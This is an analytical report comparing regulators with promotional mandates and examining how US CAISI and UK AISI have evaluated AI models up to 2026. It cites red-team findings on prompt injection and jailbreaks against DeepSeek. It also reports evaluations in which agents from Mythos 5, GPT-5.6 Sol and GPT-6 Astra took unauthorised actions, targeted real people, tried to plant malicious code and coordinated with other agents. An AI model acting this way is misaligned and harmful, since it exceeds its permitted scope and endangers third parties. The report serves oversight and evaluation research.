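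The 737 MAX is weak evidence about what happens when a government removes a promotion mandate, since Congress had left much of the FAA's in place. The FAA depended on Boeing because it did not have enough engineers to check a modern airliner by itself, and it would have had the same shortage with no duty to encourage aviation.

The FAA's wider record is also much better than these crashes suggest. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. The FAA oversaw one of the safest periods in the history of flying while it had a duty to encourage the industry, perhaps because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The argument that safety and promotion go together is weaker in industries where the people at risk are not the customers.

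### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's work says that the interior secretary, James Watt, created MMS in 1982 because the US Geological Survey had failed to balance royalty collection with its scientific work. MMS was thus meant to fix an earlier awkward combination of duties, and politicians welcomed it. Its mandate was less openly promotional than the FAA's, but more drilling brought the government more revenue.

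On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and several million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later, with the well still leaking, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to be split up. He called its missions "distinct and conflicting" (Department of the Interior, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*, 2010). The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* notes that investigators had found mismanagement, ethical lapses and conflicts of interest at MMS before the spill, and that the government was already making changes.

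President Obama's national commission on the spill reported in January 2011. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes its judgement that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, which conflicted with its safety duties. The commission also said that MMS did not require a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a sealed well is leaking, and had no detailed rules on testing the cement in a well. The crew's misreading of a negative-pressure test contributed heavily to the blowout. But the commission said that responsibility for these gaps in the rules was "best not assigned to MMS alone" (reprinted in Landowner Law, 2011).

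Ignorance may explain some of the gaps just as well as the mandate to promote industry does. The National Academies found that both the industry and the authorities had "misplaced trust" in blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, despite years of warnings. The oil companies risked their own rigs and billions of dollars on this equipment, so leniency towards industry cannot be the only reason the authorities trusted it.

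ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported that the commission's leading recommendation was a safety agency completely separate from the people who leased the seabed. The commission told the House Natural Resources Committee that regulators needed political autonomy and technical expertise as well as a new structure. By October 2011 the Department of the Interior had one office for revenue, one bureau for leasing and another for safety. The department's order creating them, *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), promised "independent safety and environmental oversight", but all three stayed in a department that wanted oil production.

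This division lasted less than 15 years. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced in April that it would recombine leasing and safety to improve coordination and efficiency, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order in July. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Democrats and environmentalists objected, and that people who had investigated the regulation of offshore drilling around the time of the spill warned that the merger could harm safety.

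In the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that the two bureaus had duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff, and that a merger would serve the president's "energy dominance" priorities. He also said that reviews of the disaster had blamed company failures rather than the way the department had organised MMS. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's remark about a built-in incentive, though the commission agreed that companies had made serious mistakes. Revenue collection stays separate, and the new director must set out clear lines of authority for enforcement and report on safety measures within a year.

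Neither side can easily show what the split achieved, because after the spill the department also introduced stricter well-control rules, compulsory safety management systems and checks by outside experts. Any of these could explain a better safety record. The department reports about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, but this figure does not measure how thorough they were.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

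Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated nuclear plants, but from 2001 it was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Its position resembled that of the British AI institute in DSIT before July 2026, except that NISA had enforcement power.

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tepco. It found that Tepco and the nuclear regulator, NISA, had known for years that a large tsunami could cause a total loss of power, and that NISA had let Tepco decide when to strengthen the plant. Another power company, Chubu Electric, disclosed in 2011 that NISA had once asked it to arrange supportive questions for a public meeting about a reactor. The request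 is unusually direct evidence of a regulator doing promotional work, even though NISA had no promotional duty of its own.

The government replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. Many of its staff came from NISA, much as the NRC's had come from the AEC, but the new law restricted their return to ministries that promoted nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, its first such refusal under the post-Fukushima rules.

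The refusal suggests that the new regulator can rule against the industry. But Fukushima had also turned much of the public against nuclear power and led to stricter standards, so NISA might have behaved differently after the disaster too. The parliamentary commission warned that new names and new people would not be enough to solve the problem.

### Britain's agriculture ministry and BSE

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food looked after the interests of British farming and the food industry, and shared responsibility for food safety with the health department. Its vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") in 1986. Ministers spent years assuring people that beef was safe. In March 1996 they announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new, fatal human brain disease, which has since killed more than 170 people in Britain.

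Lord Phillips led the public inquiry, and his report of October 2000 supports separation less than any of the other official findings. He concluded that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers and that the government had not lied. Officials and ministers sincerely thought the risk to people was remote, but they were so anxious to avoid a scare that their reassurances misled the public. However, he also found that officials had restricted information about BSE in the first half of 1987, partly because they were worried about exports. A food safety body with no interest in exports would have had less reason to do this, although it would have known no more than the ministry about whether people could catch the disease.

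The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, six months before Phillips reported. It answers to Parliament through health ministers and has a legal power to publish its advice to government. That power addresses the fault Phillips found most clearly, since the ministry failed mainly in what it told people.

Separation also had a drawback. In 2010 the government moved some of the agency's work on food labelling and nutrition to other departments. After horsemeat turned up in products sold as beef in 2013, the National Audit Office found that the division of responsibilities had caused confusion. Critics of separation would predict this lack of coordination, although the confusion came from the later change in 2010 and not from taking food safety out of the agriculture ministry.

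### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Carrigan (2012) studied how agencies with several duties usually perform, which four disasters cannot show. *Structured to Fail?*, the doctoral thesis behind his 2017 book of the same name, uses the White House budget office's ratings of almost every federal programme, made between 2002 and 2008 with the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Carrigan took the part of each rating that measured whether a programme achieved its goals, and combined the scores for 1,062 programmes into an average for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

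He counted an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about 9 points lower on average than the others. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and political leaning, and again when he compared only agencies within the same department. Given his margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. Agency scores ranged from 2.5 to 93.25, so a gap of 9.5 points is noticeable but hardly enough to predict how any one agency will perform.

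The Cato Institute review reports larger gaps, with multiple-purpose regulators scoring 32% lower than other regulators and 17% lower than agencies that did not regulate. These percentages seem to use the multiple-purpose regulators' own score as the base. With the other groups' scores in the thesis as the base, the gaps are 24% and 15%. The first comparison is also fragile because it depends on only 11 agencies.

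The multiple-purpose regulators averaged 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on their other programmes. Carrigan concludes that they performed "equally inadequately on both". If other duties crowded out regulation, the regulatory programmes should have scored lower than the rest. The result contradicts the idea that regulators typically sacrifice safety to their other duties, and it counts against a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction.

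He thinks confusion about goals is part of the explanation. In staff surveys, about 29% of employees at multiple-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere, which is a small difference. His later paper *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* identifies a more specific explanation, the conflict between helping and restraining the same people.

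Mixing different kinds of non-regulatory work mostly did no measurable harm. The exception was agencies that combined services run directly by federal staff with other programmes, which scored 11 points lower. Some of these agencies may also be regulators, so it is hard to tell which combination caused the lower scores.

Officials in George W. Bush's administration made the ratings, and they scored agencies with more conservative reputations higher, a weakness Carrigan discusses at length. Moving from roughly the Department of Labor's political position to the Department of the Interior's was associated with an 11-point rise, more than the effect of combining duties. Carrigan controlled for agencies' political reputations, so this pattern would distort his result only if the raters also treated multiple-purpose regulators differently for some other reason. But it suggests that the scores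 reflect the raters' opinions as well as agencies' performance.

The ratings are also a poor measure of scrutiny. An agency that met its own goal of 500 inspections could score well even if its inspectors missed every serious problem. Few of the 38 agencies may have had a promotion mandate in the strict sense, because a regulator that also paid for research would count as having mixed duties. The comparison therefore supports the claim that mixed duties make an agency harder to run more strongly than the claim that promotion makes a regulator lenient.

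In the same ratings, programmes in agencies independent of the main departments tended to score better, which mildly supports structural separation. But these agencies are also further from political control, which could affect the scores more than the agencies' other duties do.

### Politics or capture at the Minerals Management Service

In the popular account, the oil industry had captured MMS. Shortly before the spill, the department's inspector general had reported that some employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarises Carrigan's reply that most of this happened in the revenue unit, which did different work from the safety regulators and was in a different place. He added that if revenue collection had been undermining safety, Congress would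 probably have noticed. Instead, Congress concentrated its hearings for years on how well MMS collected money, and paid little critical attention to how it regulated drilling.

Carrigan puts more weight on what politicians and the public wanted. According to the Cato Institute review, Congress almost abolished MMS a little over a decade after creating it, so the agency had good reason to produce results Congress valued. In 1995 Congress passed the Deepwater Royalty Relief Act, and MMS took on a mission to lease more of the seabed. Revenue rose, and Congress and the industry were content. President Obama and members of Congress generally praised the agency until the spill, then condemned its design. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan describes how divided Americans were over oil at the time, with one side summed up by the chant "drill, baby, drill".

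If he is right, a separate safety regulator would have faced the same Congress and the same demand for oil. The AEC's regulators had a similar problem with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

His argument is convincing about the scandals, since gifts to royalty collectors do not explain a missing rule on cement. It is less convincing about Congress, because legislators who seldom looked at safety were poorly placed to notice that something was undermining it. The distance between the revenue unit and the regulators also rules out only revenue collection as an influence on safety. Leasing could still have influenced it, because MMS's offshore energy programme contained both the regulators and the staff who leased the seabed. This matters for the 2026 merger, in which Burgum kept revenue separate but put leasing and safety back together.

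Political demands are also hard to distinguish from a promotion mandate. Congress did not need a law telling the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to promote oil if it could reward the agency for leasing and threaten to abolish it.

In a 2017 book, Carrigan accepts that the need for coordination can sometimes justify combining duties. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is one example. After the financial crisis, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that supervising banks gave the Fed information it needed to set monetary policy. Critics replied that the Fed might use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as a supervisor. In 2010 Congress left supervision with the Fed but created a vice chairman to oversee it, and gave consumer protection to a new bureau with its own head, formally inside the Fed. Congress could therefore treat two kinds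 of regulation at the Fed differently, depending on how closely each was tied to the Fed's other work.

### Why disasters are a poor sample

People study these four agencies because they failed. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country has 200 safety regulators, 40 of which also promote their industries. If 5% of each group fails badly over some period, two promoters and eight others will fail. If promotion doubles the risk, four promoters and eight others will fail. In both cases, someone who reads only about the failed promoters will find a persuasive story about conflicting duties. To learn whether promotion raised the risk, they would also have to count the promoters that did not fail and the failures among ordinary regulators, such as the NRC at Three Mile Island.

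The choice of remedy is also poor evidence about the cause, because in all four cases the government had settled on its main reform before the principal official inquiry reported.

| Body | Government chose its reform | Principal inquiry reported |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | October 1996 | August 1997 |
| MMS | May 2010 | January 2011 |
| NISA | August 2011 | July 2012 |
| Agriculture ministry | November 1999 | October 2000 |

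Ministers had earlier reports and advice to draw on, and waiting for a full inquiry can leave a dangerous arrangement in place. But dividing an agency is also a quick way to be seen to act. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), Carrigan discusses the need to resist reorganising an agency after a disaster.

A long period without another disaster doesn't prove that a reform worked. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic spill is 2% a year. The chance of 15 years without one would be 74% if the reform changed nothing (0.98¹⁵) and 86% if it halved the risk. Because such a period is likely either way, the lack of another disaster between the division of MMS and the 2026 merger could not show whether the division reduced the risk, even if no other rule had changed.

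Most weak scrutiny never causes an accident. An inspector who approves a badly cemented well that happens to hold leaves the same record as one who carefully checks a good well. Having a second team repeat some inspections would measure the quality of scrutiny directly. This should be easier for AI testers than for oil inspectors, because two teams can test identical copies of a model.

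## The American centre's record since June 2025

The American centre has published at least five assessments of Chinese AI models since June 2025. NIST's recent lists of the centre's work include no comparable report on an American model. A promotion mandate could explain this, but so could the centre's problems in 2026, when it lost two directors, was caught up in a dispute among White House officials and had very little money.

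The centre's assessments and budget are public, but most accounts of who gave which order come from unnamed officials, some of whom probably took sides in the dispute.

The table lists what to expect under each of four explanations. Security secrecy means withholding findings that could help an attacker. Factional politics is a form of political control in which officials compete for influence or punish opponents.

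| Decision | Promotion | Security secrecy | Factional politics | Small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing assessments | Reports on foreign models, silence about American faults | Silence about dangerous abilities in any model | Silence while officials argue over who controls testing | Fewer reports on all models |
| Announcing agreements with developers | Plenty of publicity | Publicity without technical details | Withdrawal if a rival office objects | Fewer agreements |
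| Choosing a director | Someone companies like | Someone with security experience | Removal of anyone linked to an opponent | Trouble recruiting and keeping people |
| Restricting American models | No restrictions | Restrictions on models that help attackers | Restrictions on companies out of favour | No clear effect |
| Supervising the centre | Officials responsible for growth | Security officials | Whoever wins the dispute | No clear effect |

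### Reports on Chinese models up to May 2026

In September 2025 the centre compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 standard sets of tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

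The security results were worse for DeepSeek. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

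Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He was using a test report to sell American AI. The tests may still be accurate, but a foreign buyer could reasonably wonder whether he would have welcomed a report that favoured DeepSeek.

In December the centre reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind leading American models. Kimi scored 40% on one set of hacking tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The centre also reported that Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 on a mathematics test. The report counted downloads too, which helps the government follow the competition with China but has little to do with whether the model is safe.

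The centre's next subject was DeepSeek V4 Pro. In its report of 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It based this on a statistical method from school testing, which treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

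The centre estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, which means about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

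The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the centre showed a widening gap between the United States and China, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. The journalist also thought the centre probably had a political agenda.

The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. V4 Pro was within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all six tests of science, mathematics and ordinary software repair. It was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three, which covered hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting programs in another language. DeepSeek, which sells V4 Pro, had reported results from a different set of tests, in which the model was roughly level with recent American models.

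The centre had good reasons for its choice. Two of the three difficult tests were private, so developers could not easily train a model on the answers, and the centre committed to the whole set before seeing the results. However, outsiders cannot fully check a private test, and the hacking score was an estimate from a sample of the tasks.

The cost comparison gives a better idea of the centre's fairness. Staff looked for an American model with similar performance and prices, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In 2025 the centre had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best. The centre published this shift in DeepSeek's favour, which an office concerned only with selling American AI would have preferred to leave out.

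### What the centre publishes about American models

The institute published reports on American models under its old name. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists its pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since the 2025 change, American models have appeared in the centre's reports mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. The centre has reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, but not what weaknesses government testers found in it. Some results reach the public through partners, as Scale AI's chemistry results did.

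Part of the difference comes from written instructions. NIST's March 2026 slides for its outside advisers quoted the AI Action Plan's direction to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate" (NIST, 2026). The agreements with American developers instead provide for sharing results confidentially, so that the companies can improve their safeguards. Staff also need these companies to waive their terms of service before trying to break a model's safeguards. Staff don't need permission to download and attack an open-weight Chinese model, which its developer has released for anyone to run.

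An honest tester with no interest in promotion might therefore publish more about Chinese models. But in August 2026 the British institute published embarrassing findings about models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though it also depends on American companies' cooperation.

The slides are also the best evidence that promoting AI had affected the centre's plans. The first of its five "focus areas" was spreading AI through the American economy. The others were making international conditions favourable to American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure use of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. Finding faults in American models fits under secure use, and another slide set the goal of leading evaluations of both American and foreign models. A third promoted the centre's automated attack system by highlighting its success in showing that Chinese models were more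 vulnerable.

The centre was also helping organise discussions of barriers to AI adoption in health care, finance and education, and planned evaluations to lower those barriers. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, this work takes time that a small staff could spend on testing. NIST did not say how many hours each activity took. Better tests could also remove some barriers by showing hospitals which systems work.

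Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional committee in January that the centre should focus on standards. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he argued that good standards would "empower the proliferation of this technology across many industries". The committee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, put more emphasis on evaluations, because other regulators could use them.

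### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer. In the Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, unnamed sources said that officials had abruptly asked him to resign and that some in government blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic.

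If they were right, factional politics explains Burns's removal well. A wish to promote AI does not, because a body trying to please AI companies would be unlikely to dismiss a respected recruit from one of them, though some of Anthropic's competitors may have been pleased. There was also a legitimate reason to worry about Burns, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, but that was equally true when officials appointed him.

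His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. ABC News' version of the Associated Press report gives no reason, so his departure is weak evidence for or against any of the four explanations. The centre kept some highly qualified staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended and was still the centre's head of AI safety in July.

### The agreements of May

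In May, the Commerce Department announced the centre's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down. The agreements should have been good publicity, especially as the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations.

Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal. The officials were still preparing an executive order on testing and may not have wanted a Commerce Department office to seem to set policy first.

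A dispute over who was in charge is a better explanation for the announcement's removal than promotion or secrecy. It would also explain why officials took the announcement down while the centre, by Transformer's account, continued to test models. Removing it makes little sense as promotion, since the companies would benefit from having it online, and secrecy is unconvincing because the department had already made the agreements public.

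### The June order and the halt to publication

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing. The Wall Street Journal's sources described it as a victory for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Some officials complained that the order assigned work the centre was already doing to a new group. A national security memo published the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but did not mention the centre.

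About a week after the order, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper that the whole administration was working closely together.

The centre published two more assessments in July, both of Chinese models. The first was of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July on its cover but gives the company's market value as of 17 July, so staff must have edited it after the cover date. Whichever date is used, they were still working on it after the halt.

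The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were mixed, though some were clearly good. The centre judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar in overall ability to an American model released about six months earlier. None of the publicly available attacks hijacked it. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

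The method was also fairly generous to GLM-5.2. On the mathematics tests, staff used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The model scored 5–10% lower without it, so a centre crudely promoting American AI would have left it out.

The safeguard comparison favoured the American companies more. The centre tested their products with the companies' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on government-controlled servers instead of through Z.ai's own service, which it warned might give different results. The comparison is therefore a better guide to what an organisation can expect if it runs GLM-5.2 itself than to how the two countries' commercial services compare.

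On 23 July 2026 the centre and the British institute published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test of Moonshot AI's model. In one, models tried to exploit 41 known weaknesses in software used by the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which would let an attacker take control. The most cyber-capable models ran their own code on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

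The other test was an attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real company might have stopped the attack.

Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the assessment did not name the American models. It gave only their average score on the browser tasks, 76.2%, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report had named American models and given each one's score. Leaving out the names hides which company's product is most useful to an attacker. But a high score also advertises a model's ability, so the companies may not have wanted the names left out.

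These two reports are the strongest evidence for promotion in the centre's record. If officials had wanted to keep all assessments secret, they would not have published either one. Secrecy is an especially poor explanation for the Kimi K3 report. A few days before Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model, officials disclosed that it could sometimes take over a weakly defended network. They may have decided that companies needed the warning, but companies that use American models need warnings too.

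Other explanations are possible. Officials may have been following the Action Plan's instruction to publish on Chinese models, or the halt may have been looser than the newspaper's sources believed. The centre had published no report on an American model in the year before the June halt, so the halt cannot have caused that earlier gap.

After July the centre published less in general. In late November, NIST still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as the news item on the centre's main page. The centre was still publishing some work, although press reports sometimes imply that it had stopped. Its guide to preparing for incidents during AI training and testing headed a list of NIST updates in mid-November. The guide could improve safety at every AI company, but the public could not learn from it what the centre had found in any particular model.

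### Restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In 2026 the administration also restricted leading American products, imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These decisions suggest that the government did not simply want to help American AI companies. The Commerce Department, which has a duty to promote economic growth, was formally responsible for the export controls.

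The centre played only a small part. Transformer reported that Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but it did not list the centre's director among the people who discussed the government's first response. Those it listed included Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross and several White House aides. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access to its models. Another official argued for easier terms for industry.

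Security concerns and factional politics could both have led to the restrictions. Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks was a real danger, but the administration was also feuding with the model's developer. Security seems a better explanation than the feud for the delay of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI made that model. However, Transformer reports little about why officials hesitated.

Industry had interests at stake throughout the argument over Anthropic's models, but the people who cared about those interests could lobby the officials making the decision and had no need to influence the centre's tests. The restrictions are therefore good evidence of the government's priorities, but very little evidence of whether promoting AI affected the centre's findings.

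### How much money the centre has

Reports of the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's total of about $15 million for the year includes half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan, which the centre is spreading over two years.

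The loan also explains why the Associated Press puts the centre's money at about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts it at just over a sixth. They probably started from similar British figures, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million.

Kratsios told the House science committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said it was hard to recruit testers who could earn much more in private companies. Obernolte, who was sponsoring a bill to establish the centre in law, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

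Transformer notes that some OpenAI and Anthropic safety documents credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities but list none found by the American centre. A shortage of money and staff could explain the difference, since the British institute had more than three times as many staff. But the American centre may also have found vulnerabilities that the companies did not credit to it or that the government kept secret. In 2025 OpenAI did credit it with finding serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

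The budget is a poor explanation for what the centre chooses to publish. Its annual appropriation was also $10 million when it published reports on American models under its old name. Those reports may have cost less because the British institute shared some of the testing. But the centre had enough staff and computing power to finish five reports on Chinese models, and it could have used some of those resources for a public report on an American one.

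### The hidden framework and the White House's role

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping some details secret would make it harder for developers to game the tests, but the government could publish the basic procedure and each agency's role without revealing them.

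Promotion might also explain the secrecy, because weak terms would embarrass both the government and the companies that accepted them. Officials may equally have failed to agree on who should do what. The delay in publishing is consistent with all three explanations.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Two months later, the White House was reportedly planning to have three of the centre's senior officials answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed senior Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre, according to a report from The Information relayed by CNA.

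If that is true, Lutnick brought in the White House around the time it removed Burns, well before the June halt. It would then be wrong to describe the later changes only as an attack on his department, as some complaints in June seemed to. But the official who told the story may have wanted to make Lutnick look less like the loser. By November, according to two former officials, the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

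Cairncross and Kratsios may want different priorities for the centre. Cairncross had pushed for more attention to security and told the centre to stop publishing. Kratsios wanted standards that would help AI spread, although he also supported more money for testing. It is therefore unclear from their joint role whether security or promotion will matter more.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy and executive discretion. He was referring mainly to Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. But the White House also said that the force would help ensure "continued U.S. leadership", and Trump said it would keep the country dominant in AI. Security officials can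 also be tasked with promoting American AI, so giving them control of the centre would not necessarily make it more willing to criticise American models.

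## The UK AI Security Institute's record since February 2025

UK AISI's public record gives little sign that its scrutiny weakened after it was renamed. It published more in the 20 months after the renaming than in the year before, and some of its later findings embarrassed companies whose models it needs for its tests. But its findings about named models concern American and Chinese products, and outsiders cannot see what it decided not to publish.

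### Publications before and after the renaming

The AI Security Institute's blog had 97 posts between February 2024 and 26 October 2026. They range from test results to staff essays, so counting them by title and summary gives only a rough comparison.

| Measure | Before 14 February 2025 | From 14 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 25 | 72 |
| Posts a month | About 2 | About 3.5 |
| Posts filed under "Organisation" | 17 | 18 |
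| Posts that name a language model the institute tested | 2 | 7 |
| Posts about bias | 0 | 0 |

The "Organisation" label mostly covers partnerships, grants and progress reports, so nearly all of the growth came from research. The labels are not strictly comparable, because the institute also put its first two evaluations of named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under "Organisation".

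The share of the institute's posts that name models in the title or summary rose slightly, from 8% to about 10%, so the institute did not become more reluctant to name them. In a May 2024 evaluation, it had introduced the five language models it tested only as "already used by the public" (AISI, 2024).

The increase in the institute's posts does not prove that its scrutiny improved, because it could have published more even while becoming more timid. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and about 100 employees two years later, and the models it tested had developed more alarming capabilities.

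### Findings that companies would not have welcomed

In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because the company feared what the model could do to computer networks. The institute found that the model was significantly better at multi-step cyberattacks, and published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model. It then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts.

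These findings were useful warnings, but Anthropic probably did not mind them much. It had already said that Mythos was dangerous, and a high hacking score also shows customers that a model is capable.

In December 2025 the institute reported that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they had tried. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* included this finding in a sentence that ended "huge strides are being made". The department pointed out that testers had needed only minutes to find a general way around one model's rules, but several hours for a later model. Safeguards can be improving and still be possible to bypass, but the department emphasised the improvement. It also said that protection varied across companies, which is little help to a buyer who wants to know which company's protection is weakest.

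AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covered AI agents' unauthorised actions and was much less comfortable for the companies. It named the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave the number of actions that came from each. The agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The most serious attempts failed, and staff found no evidence of real-world harm.

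The institute also criticised itself. Its staff had given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. The institute said it planned to have METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI, review the incident. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the agents had such free access to the internet, but he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the institute's decision to switch off the developers' filters.

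The report is slightly weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because the institute could hardly have kept the incident secret. It had to contact GitHub, the website where the agents had tried to plant malicious code, and other people the agents had targeted. It also pointed out, fairly, that the public could not buy the models in the form it had tested. But the institute could have published a vaguer account without naming the companies, and it returned to the subject on 23 October with a post about why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

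On 28 September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Three days before, ITPro had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold their next models from the institute, so the institute was criticising a company whose cooperation was in doubt. The finding was already public, because *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, had discussed it earlier that month. Socket also described a different simulation in which Astra received 34 serious warnings, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new model did not behave better or worse in every test.

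### Social harms and loss of control

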